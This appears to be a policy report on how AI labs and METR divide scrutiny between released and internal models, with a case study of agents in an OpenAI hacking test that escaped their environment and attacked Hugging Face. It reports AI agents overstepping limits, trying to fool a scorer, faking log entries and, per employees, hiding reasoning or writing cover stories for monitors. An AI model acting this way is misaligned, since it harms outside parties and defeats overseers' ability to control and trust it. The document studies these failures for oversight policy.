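METR is the best place to look for a trade-off, because it does both kinds of work and can't take on everything companies offer it. The autumn assessment took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks. METR has not published a comparable figure for a release test. If three people worked full-time through the ten days of access, a release test would take six person-weeks, and the autumn assessment would have taken as much staff time as four or five of them.

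Yet METR kept up its release tests during the autumn assessment. It published its summary for Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and the one for Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and its observations on Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September. These tests were small, but so was the test of Mythos 5 in June, two months before the autumn assessment began. METR's list of evaluation reports, with nine for 2025 and two for 2026, overstates the decline, because METR published at least five summaries of release tests between June and November 2026, four on Anthropic's models and one on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

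The clearest case of one kind of scrutiny displacing another is METR's decision to run the broader pilot instead of evaluating GPT-5.5 directly. If that decision is typical, evaluators with access to both released and internal models will tend to favour company-wide work, and their release tests are more likely to be displaced than their scrutiny of internal models.

METR may not be typical. It has argued since early 2025 that release tests are inadequate, and its agreements for them are unpaid, so it loses no income by turning one down. A firm that sold release tests would have more reason to keep doing them. METR has also been growing while continuing both kinds of work. In its progress report for March to June 2026, METR credits donors and strong applicants for a round of hiring that included researchers, engineers and operations staff, but it doesn't say which kind of work attracted the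 donations.

Some of METR's effort serves both kinds of work. For example, METR needs more hard new tasks to find the limits of a model, whether or not the company plans to release it. METR has also published the software it uses to run large-scale evaluations, and at least one government unit uses it. With Mythos 5.2, the same days of testing informed both a release and a company-wide assessment.

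METR's staff also do work that belongs to neither category. They investigated the agents in the Hugging Face incident, and with Redwood Research they spent three weeks inside OpenAI looking for weaknesses in the company's oversight of its internal agents. METR also works with the British institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office, so more government testing might add less capacity than it seems to if governments draw on the same experts.

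Company staff time is another limit. Anthropic employees have to answer the questionnaires, prepare the data and sit for the interviews, and METR thanked staff at all four companies for the substantial effort they put into the pilot. METR probably most wants to interview the employees who know most about internal models, whether it is testing a release or assessing the company. To tell whether one kind of work is displacing the other, a record of the person-days METR and the companies spent on each project, and of the evaluations METR turned down, would be much more useful than a count of reports.

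## Case report: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside researchers have published accounts that together show in unusual detail how OpenAI supervised a strong unreleased model.

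The test, called ExploitGym, asks each agent to exploit a specific flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and let some run for days. It meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another, but they exchanged messages through a shared internal service. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on this improvised message board, roughly 700 of which joined the attack. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on the research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also available to the public. These shares don't show which model was more prone to join, because they also depend on how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched.

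Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI's scorer didn't run the check they were trying to evade, so the attack didn't help them.

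### Warnings before the breach

The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August gives this sequence:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
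| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the shared service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 11 to 13 July | Nothing | Agents broke into Hugging Face, which shut them out on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a breach | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July |
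| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its role publicly |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as missing warning signs and failing to act on them. Before the breach, the failure to act was the bigger problem. Staff had seen a message board in late May, and the responders on 27 June recognised that agents were using one. But the people in charge on 5 July treated the outage as a security fault in one piece of software. Rebuilding the service wiped the board as a side effect, and the agents made another within days.

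OpenAI gives no reason for the advice of 27 June. A possible reason is that an alert about hacking looks like a false alarm when it turns out to come from a hacking test. Tests of dangerous capabilities are generally hard to supervise in this way, because the behaviour that should worry people resembles the behaviour they asked for.

The alert on 19 July was partly luck, because it concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems that involved another unreleased model. Without that attack, OpenAI might have taken longer to find out, although Hugging Face's investigation had already turned up an OpenAI address and would probably have led back to the company. OpenAI writes in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in a summary post of the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that they "should have".

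### Safeguards that customers' copies had

OpenAI's filters block dangerous hacking requests before they reach the models its customers use. The system prompt in its coding product, Codex, instructs agents to stay within bounds. Codex can also have a second model review risky actions, then block them or ask the user. None of these safeguards was running during the test. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack with its filters off, so the gap in safeguards was between customer use and testing, as well as between a released model and an unreleased one.

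After the incident, OpenAI tried these safeguards on similar tests and on records of the attack. The filters would have flagged the activity, but they would also have flagged agents that were doing the test honestly, so this result is less informative than the other two. In preliminary experiments, running the models with the product's usual software and system prompt could reduce their tendency to attack systems outside the task more than a hundredfold. The reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked.

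Outsiders can't easily repeat the comparison of prompts. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI left out the exact instructions it had given the agents.

OpenAI also has monitors that check a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting, for signs of deception, cheating or data theft. Before the incident, these monitors covered many of OpenAI's frontier training runs and most use of its internal coding agents. According to the technical report, OpenAI had concentrated on monitoring internal coding and given less attention to research workloads. The monitors did not run on the tests that led to the breach.

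OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be true, but OpenAI is assessing its own product. For its review of the incident, it tuned its monitors to find the kinds of behaviour it knew had occurred. If the monitoring behind the claim includes those changes, the claim is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch unfamiliar behaviour.

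Paging the security team might not have stopped the test either. On 27 June a tool raised an alert, and people investigated it and correctly identified the source, but the run continued. Better monitoring would have given OpenAI another chance to act, with more evidence of what the agents were thinking. Whether staff would have used that chance depends on the company's rules and habits.

### What outsiders could check

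Wijk and Cotra work at METR. Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, and was on contract to METR. The three spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August, read about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, and spoke at length with nine researchers. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

The investigation covered how the agents behaved and, by agreement, not whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how well the company investigated, or whether its remedies were adequate. Wijk and colleagues also did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, so they did not confirm the claim about the extra day's warning. They come closest in a footnote, where they write that the filters for hacking would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions but note that the question was outside their remit.

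Their findings lend the claim some indirect support. The agents often stated in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and sometimes that it was unethical, but very few held back. At least 20% were interested in tampering with the record of what they had done, yet they seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, so a monitor that read it would have had plenty of evidence of the attack.

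The records of the agents' actions were less trustworthy. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked some entries, so that the record showed one command while the agent ran another. Every example Wijk and colleagues found was a small experiment, but they could not rule out having missed subtler ones. OpenAI says no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The two accounts may concern different logs, but if they concern the same ones, OpenAI's statement is too strong.

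The investigators could not question the research model because OpenAI had shut it down. They had too much text to read, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have caught any. OpenAI also removed some details of how the research model was trained and used that might have helped readers judge why it got so little supervision.

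### Products, deliberate removal or underestimated risk

OpenAI's documents most clearly support the explanation that it removed safeguards on purpose. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had "intentionally not enabled" its deployment safeguards because the test was meant to measure hacking ability. This is reasonable for such a test, since a model that refuses every task will score zero however dangerous it is.

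But this explains only part of the gap. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and alerts a person doesn't stop the agent from solving its task, so OpenAI could have left one running without spoiling the measurement.

Underestimated risk better explains the missing monitor. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the company had focused monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs because it "considered [them] the highest-risk workloads". It presumably thought a test in a sealed environment was safer. The decisions of 27 June and 7 July also fit this explanation, since staff let agents continue, or start again, without understanding what the message board meant.

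OpenAI had some reason to foresee the danger of the July test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier case in which an unreleased model, designed to work for very long periods, spent an hour getting around the restrictions of its test environment to publish a result. OpenAI paused staff access to that model, wrote new tests based on its failures, added monitoring of whole working sessions and then restored limited access. This happened at least several weeks before OpenAI published its account on 20 July. OpenAI does not say there whether this was the model behind the Hugging Face attack. Mowshowitz, in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, calls the July test "an obviously dangerous situation" and complains that the model "got left alone for a week".

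The documents provide much less support for the idea that products drew effort away. OpenAI gave priority to monitoring its own coding agents and training runs, and the documents don't show, for example, testers leaving research runs to prepare a release or OpenAI reserving its monitors for customers' use. Monitoring under the new system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, so OpenAI had a reason to ration it. But the competition for monitoring seems to have been mainly between different kinds of internal work, although some of the training was for future products.

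Release plans may also have affected how much testing a model got. OpenAI now promises alignment tests throughout a model's life, including for models it never releases, which suggests that some of those models had been getting fewer tests. If so, the problem was that testing depended on release plans, and moving testers off products would not have fixed it.

Crowding out could still have played a part. OpenAI has not published how its safety and security staff divided their time that summer, and it is still reviewing the practices behind its slow response. A company can also more easily admit that it underestimated a risk than that it was too busy with its next launch. Outside investigators might have found something different if they had been free to ask about staffing.

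The breach also happened while OpenAI was scrutinizing a strong unreleased model, using a great deal of computing power to find out how dangerous it was. Anyone who measured scrutiny by counting tests would have counted the runs that went wrong in the company's favor. But the model lacked supervision while the test was running.

This one case is enough to show that a model can hurt outsiders before its maker releases it, and it is a concrete example of METR's argument from January 2025. It doesn't show how often such things happen. It also can't show whether OpenAI would have watched the agents more closely if it had spent less on protecting its products, because there is no otherwise identical company that spent less.

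The case is also subject to selection bias, because the public learned of it after the agents attacked a company that noticed. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic then checked its own hacking tests and found similar events that nobody had spotted at the time, so the problem was not limited to OpenAI. Both companies' cases come from hacking tests, which are a poor guide to how closely companies watch models that write code or do research.

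### What OpenAI extended afterwards

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) and all tests in which they use tools. For its stronger Astra models, the requirement covers every use with tools. These rules depend on a model's capabilities, so they apply whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

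Staff also have less freedom to let a worrying run continue. For the most serious alerts, on-call staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, responders had traced the alert to real agent activity, so under the new rule they would have been expected to pause the work if the system had rated the alert among the most serious. OpenAI is also specifying who must respond to signs of misalignment, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

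The extension of monitoring is an example of carry-over. OpenAI had developed its monitors on coding agents and training runs, and within weeks it was applying them to research tests. Its experiment with the reviewing model from Codex suggests that a safeguard built for customers can also work on an unreleased model. But work on one model helps with another only if somebody applies it there. In the *b* + *c* condition, *c* was close to zero for these tests until the break-in prompted OpenAI to turn the tools on.

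The transfer also took time and staff. OpenAI had to build more secure test environments and add new stages to its monitoring, and some research remained paused while it did so. It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. At least part of the burden therefore fell on the development of new models. OpenAI doesn't mention reducing the scrutiny of its products to free up resources for this work.

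Much of the plan concerns stronger barriers around tests. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If they are right, more will depend on the monitors and on the promised alignment tests for models that OpenAI uses only internally or to train other models. OpenAI has given no schedule for those tests and has not promised to publish the results. A model that is never released normally gets no system card, so outsiders may not learn whether OpenAI ran the tests or what they showed.

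## Proposals to even out scrutiny and the arguments over them

In November 2026, it became public that people inside OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether the companies should keep releasing their strongest models. Mills (2026) reports in *AI employees sound alarm* that Axios had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the debate. According to these sources, many employees no longer believe that their companies can safely release their most powerful unreleased models. One option under discussion was to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Some insiders wanted to stop training new ones.

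The employees' reasons were largely about control. Models that learn by trial and error get better at bypassing guardrails when cheating earns a higher score. The sources also said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the monitors. Keeping such a model internal protects it from hostile customers, but it also means that a model able to fool its monitors is working on the company's own code.

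An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. This reply addresses the fear of a rushed release but barely covers internal use. Anthropic said of internal use, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It said its responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models, and that it may hold back even when that harms its own interests.

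### A wait before a model helps build the next

Six days after the Axios report, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined federal legislation that would cover internal models as well as released ones. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the main terms. A company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or deploying one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models, and evaluators with roughly an employee's access would work inside each lab. The government could block internal deployments as well as releases.

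Amodei would also impose a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. An agency could extend it. The premise is that the most dangerous thing a new model can do is help build a stronger one before anyone understands it. Other uses would still be allowed, so the rule would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which came from a hacking test. A thief could also still steal the model's weights on the first day.

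The rule would also need to define "significantly greater capabilities". A company that improved its model in many small steps might never trigger the wait, like the company in Kwon and Casper's example that never had to disclose its changes.

Lifland, who works on AI forecasting at the AI Futures Project, estimated how far such measures would push back two milestones. One is AI that fully automates AI research, and the other is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. His median estimates, which he calls highly uncertain, are:

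| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The 60 to 90 day estimate generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement. Lifland wants a longer wait, and would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while seeking an international agreement.

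Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Because the company's research continued in the meantime, Lifland's model estimates that the pause delayed dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, a figure he thinks is slightly too low. Both views can be right, since six weeks may be a real sacrifice in a race between companies and still do little to slow the technology.

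A wait adds time for scrutiny but no extra reviewers. The time could still help a lot, since Anthropic's reviewers had only 24 hours with Mythos Preview before wide internal use. But a company that can't use a new model for research for three months could prepare it for sale instead. Unless the company must examine how the model behaves in research work, some of the extra time could go to release testing.

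### Requiring public use first

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) supports the wait but wants the model to be public during it. He proposes that no model may help build its successor until the public has been able to use it for at least 90 days. Companies could still take time to build safeguards. The public version could even refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals could not use it for that purpose during the wait. Under his rule, Anthropic could use Mythos for internal AI research only if its safeguarded counterpart, Fable, had also been available to the public.

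In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton proposes a simpler rule, under which labs could use only publicly released models for their own research. He concedes that the rule would not slow development enough on its own, but favours it because it is clear, would not badly hurt the labs' revenue and would let the United States keep its lead over China.

Suppose a company needs six weeks after training to get a model ready for release. With a 90-day wait that starts at the end of training, researchers could use the model after about 13 weeks. Under Patel's rule, which starts the 90 days at release, they would wait about 19 weeks. Brinton's rule would let them start at release, after six weeks, when the public would know about the model but would have had no time to find its faults.

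Patel expects that without such a rule, companies will release less and less of what they have. Release takes work that doesn't advance research, such as writing filters, designing interfaces and dealing with lawyers and cloud partners. New models may also become unpopular as they take over jobs. The leading company may expect to earn far more by reaching superhuman AI first than by selling access to today's models.

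Strong commercial pressure pushes in the other direction. Willison (2026) quotes the AI policy writer Dean W. Ball, who argued in June that labs have only a short period to earn good margins on a model before competitors catch up. Ball wrote that nobody builds a $100 billion data centre to serve frontier models to a hundred approved companies. His argument fits 2026 better so far, since both companies have kept releasing strong models. It would be weaker if a company could raise money based on what its internal models do for its own research.

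### Whether a model unsafe for release is also unsafe for research

Patel's case rests on the premise that the problems a company must solve before releasing a model are "a subset" of those it must solve before trusting the model to build its successor. If he is right, a company that considers its model too dangerous for the public should not use it for research either. He compares such a company to a pit bull owner who thinks the dog is too dangerous for the park but leaves it at home with the baby.

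The premise is too strong, because a company could reasonably think a model too risky to release but still acceptable for supervised research. A public model has to withstand large numbers of strangers, some of whom will try repeatedly to get help with a weapon. Patel compares such a model to a dog that attacks only when a stranger tells it to, which is safer at home. If one hostile attempt in 100,000 succeeded, a million attempts would produce about ten successes, while a few hundred vetted researchers who aren't trying to build a weapon would probably produce none.

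Amodei says the danger of misuse depends on which safeguards a developer uses and how it tests them. He says the danger of losing control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well people can look inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong.

OpenAI's tests after the Hugging Face incident suggest how far the safeguards overlap. Its filters against misuse would also have flagged agents working honestly, but the system prompt and the reviewing model from its coding product worked much better. Both address what an agent does on its own initiative, which matters to customers and the company's researchers.

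Patel argues that a monitor too weak to catch a model helping with a bioweapon can't be trusted to find rogue agents in a data centre. Some failures would count against both uses. If a model can hide its reasoning from every monitor, for example, giving the monitors more knowledge of biology won't help. But a filter may miss a bioweapon request because the user has split it into innocent-looking questions, and that failure is little evidence about whether a different monitor could spot an agent tampering with training data. A model could also pass every release test and then misbehave in research, since safe behaviour often fails to carry over to new tasks.

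Patel's argument is therefore strong when a company keeps a model internal because the model deceives its monitors, which is part of what the employees told Axios they feared, but weak when the company withholds it because customers could use it to attack hospitals. A narrower rule could bar research use only in the first case, but companies would then have a strong incentive to claim that they were worried about customers.

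AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, restates the case without the subset premise, arguing that a company should take the lower-stakes risk of releasing a model before the higher-stakes risk of building its successor. This version is easier to defend, but it assumes that release is the lower-stakes risk, which would be hard to maintain if the model helped someone start a pandemic. It also works best if release produces evidence about the danger in AI research. Patel's exemption for research tasks limits that evidence, because if the public version refuses to do AI research, months of public use will reveal little about how the model behaves when it does.

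### What public use reveals and what it permits

Rare faults are much more likely to show up in wide use than in an audit. If a fault appears once in 100,000 sessions, an audit of 2,300 sessions, the size of Anthropic's main audit of Mythos Preview, has about a 2% chance of producing it. A million customer sessions would produce it about ten times. Customers would probably notice if the model shut down the wrong jobs, as Mythos Preview did inside Anthropic, but they would never see it plant a flaw in its successor's training data.

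Release also lets people who otherwise have no access, including some safety researchers, examine the strongest model directly. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that release helps society keep up with the technology, puts advanced AI in more hands and gives safety researchers better models to study. But ninety days is too short for most academic work, given how old the typical tested model is by the time a paper appears. Most of the useful evidence during the wait would have to come from users, reporters and professional evaluators.

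The misuse is harder to undo than the secrecy, because a company can withdraw a model from customers but can't reverse an attack already carried out with it. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability, so either Patel's or Brinton's rule would have stopped staff from using it to build a successor. Patel's rule would have let staff use Mythos 5 for that purpose from about September, three months after its counterpart Fable 5 came out in June.

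Patel would accept that delay, since slowing this kind of research is part of his aim. The worse danger is that a company in a hurry to use its model for research would rush to release it. Every week of extra safeguard testing would delay the next model as well as sales. Some employees have already told Axios that they fear executives will choose profits over safety. An independent test before the 90 days began would reduce this risk, and Amodei's outline includes mandatory testing.

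### Whether public release would pull testers into product work

Patel sees the work of releasing a model as a useful brake on research, but that work could also draw testers away from studying how the model behaves inside the company. Suppose his rule leads a company to spend 30 more tester-days on release safeguards, with 10 coming from new hires and 20 from tests of research use. If the release work has a carry-over of 0.3, it contributes the equivalent of nine days of testing research use, so effective scrutiny of that use falls by 11 days.

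If outsiders' work on the public version has a carry-over of 0.5, they could make up that loss with 22 days of work, which is very little for a model with millions of users. The rule would shift the company's own scrutiny towards the product and add scrutiny from outsiders. Total scrutiny would probably rise, but the additional work would mostly concern chats and coding sessions. The company would still have to examine how the model trains other models, and the rule as Patel states it gives it no extra reason to do so.

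Another proposal would give outsiders access to internal models without releasing them to the public. *Model access for third parties* calls for "model access parity", under which outside safety researchers and auditors could use the same models as a lab's own employees. It expects public models to lag the best internal ones by about three to six months, longer than the two months that Brinton's estimate implies for Anthropic in 2026. Its main concern is that this gap will matter more as AI speeds up research, because outsiders with weaker models would get less and less done compared with the labs.

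Access of this kind would add scrutiny, because most of these researchers can't test internal models today. It would also avoid most of the misuse that a general release permits, though each new user would give thieves and spies another way in. For outsiders to study how a model behaves in research, parity would have to include some of the tools that staff connect to it and a version without its usual filters, since access through a chat window alone would be much less useful.

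### Reports on internal use

A company can also tell outsiders about its internal models without giving them access. Charnock and colleagues, in a paper for a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, worked out what such a report should contain. They sort the information into four categories and discuss what a company might lose by disclosing each. The table gives some of their sample questions:

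| Category | What the company would report | What it might lose | How to limit the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones, and what share of internal computing they use | Rivals learn its strategy and may speed up | Publish summaries, or wait before publishing |
| Usage | How long models work without human steering, and how much of the training pipeline human experts review | Trade secrets, and its reputation if oversight is thin | Describe tasks broadly; give details to trusted outsiders |
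| Safety mitigations | Which safeguards it uses, and whether it has tried to make the model fool its monitors | Attackers learn where safeguards are weak | Redact, and share documents securely |
| Governance | Who has access, which uses it forbids and how it responds to worrying behaviour | Its reputation, if internal processes are poor | Let outsiders review it in confidence |

Charnock and colleagues distinguish alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards, which catch violations. A company can usually explain how it trained a model to be honest without helping anyone get past its defences, but an attacker, or the model itself, might learn what to avoid from a description of a particular monitor. Security is therefore a weak excuse for publishing nothing about alignment training.

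They would start with four disclosures that they think would be very useful and impose little burden: which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it plans to respond, how internal models' abilities differ from those of public models, what safeguards the internal models have, and how much human experts review changes to the training pipeline. The last is probably the most useful for detecting sabotage, because an unreviewed change could pass a fault on to the next model.

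The company would report whenever its internal use changed significantly, and at least every 90 days. Charnock and colleagues prefer this to a section in a system card, which could miss internal work that did not contribute to a released model. But a company that has to report after every important change may rush its reports.

They did not analyse how much staff and money would be needed, but they expect most of it to be needed at the start, when a company has to list its internal models and set up a process. Later reports could reuse test results and the confidential summaries that some state laws require. That seems plausible for companies that already publish long system cards. But some tests would remain expensive, because benchmarks of research ability need a lot of computing power and careful set-up, and may soon be too easy for the strongest models.

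Most of this would publicise scrutiny that a company has already done. A few questions could also prompt new work, because a company that has never tried to get its model to fool its monitors would have to run the test or admit that it hadn't. Disclosure can also help outsiders find faults. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents and found several new weaknesses.

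But disclosure could also reduce scrutiny. Charnock and colleagues cite a warning from METR that companies under pressure to publish may avoid examining themselves too closely, so that they have nothing embarrassing to report. Confidential reports lessen that temptation but keep the public uninformed. Requiring answers to a fixed list of questions would help too, because the report would then show what a company had not tested.

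A report is also hard to verify. Charnock and colleagues think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, since a written record could later be used against them. This risk deters outright lies better than it deters careful wording, such as Anthropic's accurate but easily misread public statement about how much AI was speeding up its research. Amodei conceded in September that in Anthropic's long reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026).

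The sample questions don't cover how a company divides its testers' time between released and unreleased models. If such a question were added, a company that keeps these records could answer it with little effort, and could give regulators the answer in confidence. A year of such reports would show whether testers regularly moved off internal models in the weeks before a launch.

### Reviews of whole companies

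Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, wants safeguards to cover risky non-public uses of advanced models as well as public releases. A scheduled review of the whole company, like METR's pilot, covers both without requiring the company to release anything. Reviewers can compare models, see what each has access to, and check whether the documented safeguards are running.

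The review schedule has to match the pace of development, because a company that gets a new internal model every two months could use several between annual reviews. A fixed date also lets a company prepare, as nursing homes do for inspections, and relax its standards afterwards. Amodei's proposal to put evaluators inside the labs avoids both problems, because the evaluators would be there when staff start using a new model. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

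Companies and governments would first have to find these evaluators. METR's pilot has already replaced one release test, that of GPT-5.5. If every frontier lab had to take in several evaluators next year, many would probably come from the organisations and government institutes that now test releases, and from the labs' own safety teams. Scrutiny of internal models would rise at once, but total scrutiny would grow only as new evaluators gained experience. Much of the work would also involve both internal and released models, since evaluators inside a lab could examine a model before and after its release.

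Even experienced evaluators would face the lack of settled methods that Cotra describes. She notes that companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them. An evaluator inside a lab might therefore confirm that every monitor was running and still be unable to establish that the model was safe. This is a reason to give evaluators time for their own research and permission to publish their methods, rather than a checklist. Doing research also makes evaluators more expensive and slower, so a given number of them could cover fewer companies.
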